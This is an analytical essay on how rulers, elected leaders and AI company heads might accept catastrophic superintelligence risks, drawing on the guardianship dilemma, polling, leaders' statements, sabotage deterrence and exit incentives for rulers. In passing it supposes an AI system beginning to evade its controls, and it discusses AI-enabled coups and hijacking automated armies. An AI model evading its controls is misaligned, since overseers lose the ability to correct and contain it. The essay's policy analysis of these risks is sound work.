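A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), the main formal treatment, argues that the usual account overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power must then face whatever enemy the army existed to fight.

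In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how strong to make his force. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards has to survive an outside threat, which could be an invasion or a rebellion. Let s be the strength of the general's force, combining its resources with his competence, and let T be the strength of the threat. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. The general's coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and he defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling would be worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal when

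T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

McMahon and Slantchev plot their results with b at 0.25 and c at 0.3. A force of strength 4 would give the general an 80% chance of a successful coup. If the threat has a strength of 1, he would also have an 80% chance of surviving it. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to him and loyalty only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 4, his chance of surviving it falls to 50%. That lowers the value of a coup to 0.10 and the value of loyalty to 0.125, so he stays loyal.

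A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore prevent a coup by limiting the size of his force. Against a threat of 4, he can safely build the force of 4 that he wants. Against a threat of 1, he would like a force of 3 but has to stop at about 2.2. The dilemma returns when only the general knows how serious the threat is. If the ruler believes it is small, he keeps the force at about 2.2, which has a 35% chance of defeating the threat if it is actually 4. If he believes it is large, he builds a force of nearly 4, and the general attempts a coup if the threat is actually small.

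In an AI project, the people who build and run the systems would become the ruler's guardians. They would know much more than he does about what the systems can do and how close foreign rivals are to matching them. His ignorance is the kind that makes the dilemma dangerous. The builders could exaggerate a rival's progress and so get more computing power than they need to meet the real threat.

AI may also make coups easier, because plotters would need fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that this is a danger even in established democracies. It adds that project leaders could demand sole access to the newest systems, citing security or productivity. In the model, easier plotting lowers c. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the largest safe force against a known threat of 4 falls from about 4.5 to 1.6, and such a force has only a 28% chance of defeating the threat. A ruler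 who understood this would hold back his AI project, even if that left the country exposed.

Superintelligence could also remove the general's reason for loyalty. He hesitates to rebel because he would then have to fight the foreign enemy himself, but with a superintelligence under his command he might defeat that enemy easily. With no outside threat, the general in the example stays loyal only if his force is weaker than about 1.2. Foreign governments are a further danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks would only disable it.

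The ruler has some remedies. McMahon and Slantchev expect him to recruit from groups that do well under his rule, as Saddam Hussein did with Sunni Arabs, and to pick the most competent person available while limiting that person's resources. He could also have rival teams inspect each other's work. But few people can build advanced AI, so he may not find enough of them among his supporters, and limits on computing power would slow the project. A ruler who takes the guardianship dilemma seriously will therefore probably move more slowly than a government that trusts its engineers.

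### What a ruler's officials tell him

These arguments for caution assume that the ruler knows the risks. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, but an engineer who fears for his job reports 10%. His director and then the minister each halve the figure before passing it on. The ruler hears 2.5%, which is below his threshold of 5%, and launches. He may suspect that his officials are hiding bad news, but he cannot tell whether the true risk is 2.5% or 20%.

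Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* explains how even a rational dictator ends up in this position. Repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose if he later falls. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, and so makes more mistakes. Their examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Mao's Great Leap Forward, all decisions that subordinates who knew better could not stop. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes the last stage of this decline, when only sycophants are left to advise the ruler.

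Purges may make a ruler secure enough to want little from superintelligence, but they also remove the people most likely to warn him about it. The ruler willing to accept the least risk may therefore have the worst estimate of it, which considerably weakens the argument that a secure ruler would be more cautious.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers sacrifice competence for loyalty, since a ruler does better to give a skilled general fewer resources than to appoint a loyal but incompetent one who wastes them. This argument is persuasive for generals, whose skill helps to defeat the enemy, but less so for advisers whose skill lies in spotting danger. In an earlier model by Egorov and Sonin, a competent adviser is better able to tell when he would gain from betraying the ruler. Similarly, the safety engineer who best understands whether an AI system obeys the ruler would also know best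 when it might obey someone else, so a nervous ruler might prefer a less capable engineer.

News of an accident can also be slow to reach an autocrat. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a warning, because authoritarian mishandling made a failure of simple safety measures worse. An AI system that began to evade its controls might at first cause only a minor incident, which a local manager could conceal. A ruler who would have stopped the project at that point might not hear of the problem until it was too late.

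Some autocrats try to learn the truth. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) mentions research showing that autocracies with few natural resources tend to allow freer media because they need better government. It also gives Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu as an example of a dictator who fell after information stopped reaching him.

A ruler could turn to AI for advice that human officials are afraid to give. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect this to make matters worse, because AI can reinforce a regime's own ideology and fantasies. A newer Stanford study, reported in UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, gives some indirect support. Participants rated flattering and non-flattering AI systems as equally objective, though flattery made them more self-centred and dogmatic. They were ordinary users, but a ruler is more used to mistaking flattery for sound judgment.

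Autocracies can handle difficult technology. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), few observers twenty years ago expected China to become a serious technological competitor, because they thought authoritarian countries could not innovate. But while a ruler can see whether a new chip works, he may not be able to tell whether an AI system will stay under control until he has relied on it for some time.

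### When falling behind looks like the greater danger

A well-informed ruler may still gamble if he thinks he would lose his position by losing the race. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. It argues that states will race even when the risk is high, because only the winner gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

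Suppose a rival is certain to launch if the ruler does not, and any launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. To the ruler, winning is worth 1, living under the rival's dominance is worth 0.2, and death is worth 0. Launching first is then worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.1, so he launches. He would launch even if the risk were 90%, because he would face it either way. But if the risk is 50% and there is an even chance that the rival would hold back too, waiting is worth 0.525 to a secure ruler who values the status quo at 0.95, so he waits. The outcome depends heavily on what each side believes about the other.

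*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on how a race to build advanced AI could affect stability between states. In one, Fearon argues that even a rival with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed autocrat who accepted this would have less reason to hurry. But Fearon also expects advanced AI to help people conduct mass subversion campaigns, which such a ruler might fear as much as an invasion. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that rivalry leads both companies and states to cut corners on safety.

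The danger may also come from inside the regime. Suppose a secure ruler thinks there is a 30% chance that his colleagues would remove him for letting a rival get ahead, which would leave him with nothing. The status quo is then worth 0.665 to him instead of 0.95, and his threshold rises from 5% to about 34%.

China's record suggests that a regime's caution can change with its position, so a ruler who is careful while his country is ahead may not stay careful if it falls behind. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the country's AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, as leaders weighed control against growth in light of its economic and technological standing. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes a similar tension between Xi Jinping's wish for speed and the party's instinct to regulate.

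### Elected leaders and company heads

Elected leaders might also gain from an AI gamble while others carry much of the risk, and one in his last term may be in more of a hurry than a secure autocrat. In the earlier example, waiting ten years reduced the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, but a leader got the extra credit, worth 0.6, only if he was still in office. Launching now was worth 1.12. A president who must leave office before the ten years are up values waiting at only 0.9, so he launches. An autocrat with an 80% chance of still being in power values waiting at 1.33, so he waits. On these figures, any leader with more than a 41% chance of still being in power would wait.

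The president in this example is in no danger of losing an election. His interests differ from the nation's because he takes more of the gains, and he would also bear less of the losses if his successor were blamed for later harm. A leader who expects to lose the next election is instead near a threshold, but he can retire safely. Under the earlier weights, losing office is a loss of 10 for him and a fatal catastrophe is a loss of 60. Even if he were certain to be defeated and a successful launch would save him, he would accept at most a 17% risk of catastrophe to keep his job.

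Heads of AI companies can take a large part of the gains through stock, influence and fame. They may also escape much of the loss from a disaster that kills only some people or damages the economy. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, its owners normally lose at most the $100 billion. A company head may also be close to losing his job if his investors or board would replace him for falling behind.

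Some of them do acknowledge the danger. In 2023 Musk argued that AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was going to happen, so he could only choose to be a spectator or a participant (Fortune, 2023). Two years later he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and he was still building it (Fortune, 2025). His argument for taking part has the same weakness as a state's argument for racing, because it assumes that his decision has little effect on whether others continue.

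Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. A company head who believes both may think he is racing for everyone's benefit, even if he also stands to gain personally.

| Leader | Takes more of the gains | Bears less of the losses | Is near a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure autocrat | possibly, but has little left to gain | yes, for harm that leaves him in power | no |
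| Autocrat who fears overthrow | yes, if AI would protect him | yes, if he expects to die anyway | yes |
| Elected leader in his last term | yes, through credit | yes, for harm that appears after he leaves | no |
| Elected leader facing defeat | yes, through credit | yes, for harm that appears after he leaves | yes, but with a safe retirement |
| Head of an AI company | yes, through wealth and influence | yes, for harm greater than the company's value | sometimes |

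The entries for losses apply mainly to disasters that these leaders would survive. If everyone died, the president, the company head and the autocrat would lose their lives along with the public. Only a leader who already expected to die soon, from illness or at his enemies' hands, would lose much less than an ordinary citizen.

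## What is known about the wishes of rulers and publics

The thresholds in these examples were invented. To learn whether a real autocrat would accept an AI risk his nation would refuse, we would need to know which risks the nation would refuse, how he judges the prize and the danger, and whether he hopes AI will lengthen his life. Pollsters can ask citizens which risks they would refuse, but in some countries citizens cannot safely answer.

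### What Americans would refuse

The most direct evidence is *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and published the poll alongside a public call to prohibit it. Only 5% of respondents supported the present fast, unregulated development, and 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI without proof that it is safe and controllable.

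Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the 64%. (Transformer is a news site whose publisher receives donations from the institute.) About 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it once developers had confirmed they could control it and make it safe.

Some of the 30% may think superhuman AI could never be safe. Others may be like the citizens in the earlier example who refused even a launch with no risk because they preferred the world as it was. The 34% would accept some launches, depending on what they counted as proof. If respondents were ranked by caution, the median respondent would be among the 34%. The poll therefore shows a majority against launching without convincing evidence of safety, but no majority against superintelligence as such.

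Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow from 5% support for unregulated development, because some of the other 95% may have been unsure and some may have wanted a regulated American project that still reached superintelligence first.

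Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. In the poll, 67% favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The question described a pause, proposed by "some experts", that would last until stronger regulations were in place. It did not mention experts who disagree, benefits the pause would delay, or foreign rivals.

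A survey question that leaves out rivals could get a very different answer from one that includes them. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepted a risk only because it feared that China would build a superintelligence if the United States held back. If holding back were perfectly safe, it would accept no risk. A respondent who supports a pause may be imagining that everyone will stop, and might support a national project if he thought that China would carry on.

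In its fuller analysis of the same poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that most Americans expect superhuman AI to be developed despite their wish for strong safeguards. Half expect developers to build expert-level AI, a less advanced kind, with minimal safeguards.

Other polls show a worried public, but they cover more familiar kinds of AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

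People who expect harm from AI do not always reject it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but 45.4% agreed that it would make life better for the average person. These figures add up to about 115%, so at least about 15% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

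None of these results specifies the probability of the danger, so none shows how much risk people would accept. They are consistent with Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, but also with a threshold several times higher. A better poll would describe the same benefits to every respondent, vary the stated risk at random from, say, 0.1% to 20%, and tell half of them that a rival country would go ahead anyway.

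### Opinion in China and other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 50% in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. The report does not cover China or Russia.

Chinese respondents seem much more favourable to AI. The *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual review from Stanford University, cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The question is also about products people already use, so a favourable answer doesn't show that someone would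 accept a 10% risk of extinction.

Fear may distort the answers too. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, measured this with list experiments. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The list experiments put support between 50% and 70%.

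Chinese citizens probably risk less by expressing opinions about AI than about the party. They have little reason to lie about whether a chatbot is useful, but they might hesitate to tell a stranger that the government should stop a project Xi Jinping supports. A list experiment could correct for this hesitation, but not for censorship, which also affects what people believe. In 1917, many Germans who had never seen the warnings against the submarine campaign sincerely supported it.

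Nobody has good evidence of what risks the Chinese or Russian public would refuse to take. The best-documented disagreement between a leader and his public over advanced AI is in a democracy, the United States, where people tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down and the president says he does not.

### What a ruler's words can prove

Pollsters cannot ask rulers what they privately think, so the evidence has to come from what rulers say and do. A public statement is good evidence of a belief only if someone without that belief would have been much less likely to make it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a ruler fears losing control of AI. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented figures to show how three kinds of behaviour should change that estimate.

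| What the ruler does | Chance if he fears loss of control | Chance if he does not | Observer's new estimate that he fears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that AI must stay under human control | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Makes companies report serious AI accidents and shares the reports with a rival | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Halts his most advanced project while a rival continues | 10% | 1% | 91% |

Most of the public evidence is of the first kind. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A leader who was not worried might say the same to seem responsible or to encourage his rival to slow down.

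Chinese officials also warn their own companies about losing control of AI. A 2025 revision of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework* made preventing loss of control one of its principles. This is somewhat better evidence, since the framework is for AI developers in China as well as foreign governments. But it shows what officials have considered, and Xi may disagree with them about how likely loss of control is.

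"Human control" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an officer approves each attack, that engineers can switch a system off, or, to a ruler, that AI should obey him. An autocrat who wanted automated guards loyal only to himself could sincerely call for human control of AI, so the phrase does not distinguish a cautious ruler from one tempted by the prize.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

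The two governments have made a few commitments that go beyond statements. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both rulers could want that for selfish reasons, because criminals and rebels threaten governments as well as citizens.

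China's commerce ministry says Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November (for the Chinese account, see Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the arrangement a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

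CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House wanted "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name of the technology. The administration may therefore mean any AI when it talks about superintelligence, so those statements are poor evidence that anyone there has thought about a system far more capable than people.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN). News coverage up to early December does not show whether it took place.

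Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military action on its own. The evidence for this is thin. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that none of the written statements from the meeting mention the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if both governments kept the agreement, it would cover only military decisions, so either could still race to build superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

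The incident channel could become better evidence of what the rulers believe. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A ruler who did this would show his rival where his own systems had failed, a sacrifice that a ruler who saw no danger would probably avoid. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the same article, thinks September's modest results may already be near the most that the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

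Both governments have given up more for the race than for safety. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American companies lose sales from such restrictions, and Chinese companies that refuse the chips must use worse ones. This is fairly strong evidence that both governments think advanced AI is valuable, but it does not show that either leader expects superintelligence or wants it for himself.

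### Trump on slowing down

Trump has been clearer than Xi about the pace of development. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day he signed a voluntary and legally unenforceable accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

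A president can think AI is safe enough to develop at full speed and still want companies to check their work. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. If he means this, he thinks the risk is small. But he was also speaking to voters, investors and Beijing, and the accord let him answer critics without slowing anyone down.

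Trump said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve America's lead. That reason concerns the nation's interest, and a president with no personal stake might give it too. But Trump is 80 and has two years left in office, which would give him the private motive of the last-term leader in the earlier example, who hurries to get the credit. His words fit either motive, and would help to tell the two apart only if he kept the same position after the rivalry with China had eased.

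The polls also don't show that Trump is accepting a risk his nation would refuse. Americans told pollsters they wanted proof of safety, but neither the Verasight question nor the main finding of the institute's poll shows how they would weigh that proof against falling behind China. Trump may also believe the risk is lower than most Americans do, in which case he and the public could be willing to accept the same level of risk.

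### Russian statements

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to the Associated Press. He also warned of threats that were hard to predict, and said he would not want anyone to gain a monopoly. He made these remarks before today's AI systems existed, and opposing a monopoly suits a country that does not expect to win the race.

More recently, at a Moscow conference in November 2025, he said that Russia could not rely on foreign generative AI and needed its own. This fear of depending on other governments and their companies gives a ruler a reason to build AI faster.

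Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen in November 2026. The three leaders' joint statement covered United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). AI is not on that list, though the list is a short summary and may be incomplete.

### Rulers on a longer life

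Putin and Xi have revealed a little more about longevity, in a conversation they did not expect the public to hear. A microphone picked it up on 3 September 2025 as they walked to a military parade in Beijing with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. According to *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (Reuters, 2025), Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that biotechnology was advancing and that people could keep replacing their organs, grow younger as they aged and perhaps even become immortal. Xi replied that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century.

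Putin confirmed to reporters later that day that they had discussed the subject. Chinese state television, which had supplied the footage, then withdrew permission to use it and complained about how Reuters had edited it. Reuters took the video down but stood by its reporting.

The conversation is unusual evidence because neither man was addressing the public. Both were 72, about the age at which a longer life began to make a large difference in the earlier examples. But they were making small talk at a parade, Xi attributed the prediction to others, and neither man said he was seeking treatment or would take any risk to get it.

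They were also talking about biotechnology. If they believe it will extend their lives, they have less reason to gamble on AI. In Bostrom's model, with future years discounted at 3%, a ruler who expected transplants to keep him alive to 150 anyway would have about 78 years to lose instead of 12, and his threshold would fall from 73% to 28%.

Several states pay for research on ageing. Russia's national project on health technology includes anti-ageing work and has an official goal of saving 175,000 lives by 2030. Meduza and Systema reported in 2024 that Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist close to Putin, had pushed for this research, and that the health ministry had asked institutes for proposals at very short notice. The Saudi royal family set up the Hevolution Foundation, which planned to spend up to $1 billion a year on treatments to slow ageing (MIT Technology Review, 2022).

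A ruler's private wishes are hard to infer from such programmes. An ageing country has good public reasons to keep its people healthy, since healthy people can work for longer and need less care. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was still in his thirties when the foundation announced its plans, so he had time to wait for slow and careful research. Kovalchuk's role is more suggestive, but it may show only that a courtier thought the subject would please his ruler.

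No ruler is publicly known to have said that he would hurry the development of superintelligence, or accept a risk from it, to live longer. Leaders often list better medicine among the benefits of AI, but that is a much weaker claim, which an entirely unselfish leader would also make. The absence of such statements is weak evidence of what rulers want, because a ruler willing to endanger his country for a longer life would have good reason to hide it.

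## Whether threats, safe exits or checks change such a leader's choice

A government that wants to stop a foreign ruler's AI gamble must act before it knows his private motives. It can threaten him, offer him a safe way out of office, or try to ensure that he needs other people's consent to go ahead. Each of these affects some motives but not others, and a badly chosen threat can make the gamble more attractive to him.

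### Threatening to sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, and since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect.

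Their ladder of attacks starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. If that does not work, a state can openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each side should know the other's ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war.

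The proposal also requires that only "rational actors" control such projects, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists. But a rational ruler can still gamble for resurrection.

Sabotage can make the project fail or deter the ruler from starting it, but only deterrence depends on what he wants. The ruler from the earlier example has a 20% chance of keeping power if he does nothing, regards overthrow as no better than catastrophe, and faces a 50% risk of catastrophe if he launches. Launching is worth 0.5 to him and holding back 0.2. Suppose his rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, and that a stopped project leaves him no worse off than before. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, so he still tries, but the chance that his attempt ends in catastrophe falls from 50% to 5%.

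Failure will deter him only if it hurts him personally. In this case, any personal loss above about 0.033 would be enough. An attack that mainly hurts the nation may not cause him even that much loss. Suppose a strike on power stations would cause the country a loss of 0.3 on the same scale, and he feels a tenth of it. He loses 0.03 and goes ahead, while a leader who felt the whole loss would stop.

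If the rivals have only a 50% chance of stopping the project, no threat will deter him. Even if failure were certain to end his rule, trying would be worth 0.25 and holding back only 0.2. When failure means losing power, a ruler holds back only if the chance that sabotage succeeds is above

1 − S / [(1 − x) × V]

Suppose rulers value success at 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 3%. A secure ruler who values the status quo at 0.95 holds back if sabotage has more than a 2% chance of success, while the ruler close to overthrow holds back only if that chance is above 79%. The threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to deter the secure ruler, who already has less reason to gamble.

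Pressure that endangers a ruler whether or not he launches makes him more willing to launch. If foreign sanctions or support for his opponents cut his chance of keeping power from 60% to 20%, the highest risk he will accept in launching rises from 40% to 80%. A missile strike on his data centres could have the same effect if it humiliated him in front of his generals, and he might then restart the project in secret with fewer safeguards. Rivals who want to deter him should make it clear that they will leave his regime alone as long as he holds back, though he may not believe them.

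Covert sabotage avoids humiliating the ruler. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so he may mistake a sabotaged run for an ordinary failure. But if he blames his own engineers, he has not noticed any threat and will probably try again.

Essays by Kreps and colleagues from 2025 raise further difficulties for a policy of sabotage. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger may be a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and so might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise a deterrent, partly because nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. If leaders agree with him, they have less reason to risk a war over a data centre, and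 an ambitious ruler may doubt that they would go beyond covert attacks.

He could also try to protect his data centres from sabotage by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The cost may not deter a ruler who is spending his nation's money, but one who expects a coup within a year or two cannot wait that long. Sabotage is therefore a more promising way to stop a hurried project than to deter its leader.

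Mueller also considers rewards, such as sharing technology, as a way to dissuade states from attacking each other's AI projects. Rewards might dissuade a ruler from starting such a project too. If he wants superintelligence for its medicine, a believable promise of access would reduce what he gains by being first. If he fears what will happen to him when he loses power, he needs a safe way to leave.

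### A prize for leaving on time

The Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership is meant to make leaving office more attractive. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation offers $5 million over ten years to a former African head of state or government who won a democratic election, served the term the constitution allowed, left office within the past three years and led exceptionally well. In *Beyond Term Limits*, Gebeye (2021) describes the prize as help with the "end game problem", a president's choice between obeying a term limit and trying to escape it.

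Frankel writes in *The Ibrahim Prize for Excellence among African Leaders* that the $5 million prize could be enough to persuade a president in his last lawful term to leave office, if he wants to go honestly but expects little money, no public platform and perhaps prosecution by his successors. A president whom power has already corrupted will probably ignore the prize.

A leader cannot count on winning the Ibrahim Prize. If he thinks he has a one in three chance, it is worth about $1.7 million to him on average. The committee often chooses nobody. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) announced no winner for the third year running, and the foundation (2025) announced none for 2024 either. Frankel suggests letting leaders qualify for five or ten years after leaving office, so that a good president would be less likely to lose to a rival who retired at the same time.

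Nobody has shown that the Mo Ibrahim prize changes what leaders do. The first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, left office in 2005, before the foundation that awards it existed. In 2013 Frankel thought it was too early to judge, since a president elected in 2007 would not finish two five-year terms until 2017. Africa Is Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) argues that there was still no proof of an effect, and that a president can make far more money by staying in power. It reports that 28 African countries changed their presidential term limits 47 times in total between 2000 and 2018.

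That count is weak evidence against the prize, because it includes years before anyone could win it. Six of the ten countries that the article lists as having abolished their term limits did so before the first award in 2007. Blattman's *Mo's money* questions the prize's incentives by citing Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who ran for a third term instead of retiring. But Uganda abolished its limit in 2005, so Museveni did not have the prize to consider when he cleared the way to run again.

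Precedent may matter more than money. The political scientist Alexander Noyes cites Daniel Posner and Daniel Young, who found that between 1990 and 2015, in all ten cases where a president had stepped down at a two-term limit, his successor did not seek a third term either. Ten cases is a small sample, and countries whose first president obeys the limit may already have stronger courts and parties. Still, a president who leaves safely shows the next one that it is possible.

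Safety may also matter more than money. *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) argues that presidents' decisions about term limits depend partly on their chances of keeping their assets and immunity from prosecution. The prize offers no immunity and excludes unelected rulers, who include many of the leaders with the most to fear from losing power.

### Exile and the threat of prosecution

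Exile used to offer such rulers safety. Opponents who promised to spare a ruler could break the promise after taking power, but they could not easily harm one who had moved abroad. Idi Amin of Uganda settled in a Saudi villa, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti on the French Riviera.

Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, argues that in 1998 exile became less safe for leaders responsible for mass atrocities. That year Britain arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. Before 1998, leaders responsible for mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely than other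 leaders to do so.

Charles Taylor's case shows why a promise of exile lost much of its value. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over. Western governments and human rights groups kept pressing Nigeria to surrender him, and George W. Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until he did. Nigeria handed Taylor over in 2006, and an international court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

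*The Price of Justice*, an early conference draft by Krcmaric (2014), compares 5,257 years of leaders' rule before 1998 with 2,224 years from 1998 to 2010. It counts a leader as culpable once state forces under him have deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group in a sustained campaign. After 1998, the odds that a culpable leader went into exile in a given year were about 88% lower than for other leaders, allowing for how seriously civil war or revolt threatened each leader. Exile is rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about a third to one of 98%.

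Krcmaric also tested whether the change could be due to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped protecting many of their clients. He found no difference in the rate of exile between culpable and other leaders from 1989 to 1997. He then used the data to find the year in which culpable leaders' rate of exile changed most, which was 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest.

Krcmaric argues that culpable leaders without a safe exile gamble for resurrection by fighting on. In the draft's 94 conflicts between governments and rebel groups after 1998, those under culpable leaders were about half as likely to end at any given time as those under other leaders. In the 268 conflicts before 1998, they were an estimated one-fifth less likely to end, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance. The evidence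 that prosecution reduced exile is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prolonged wars.

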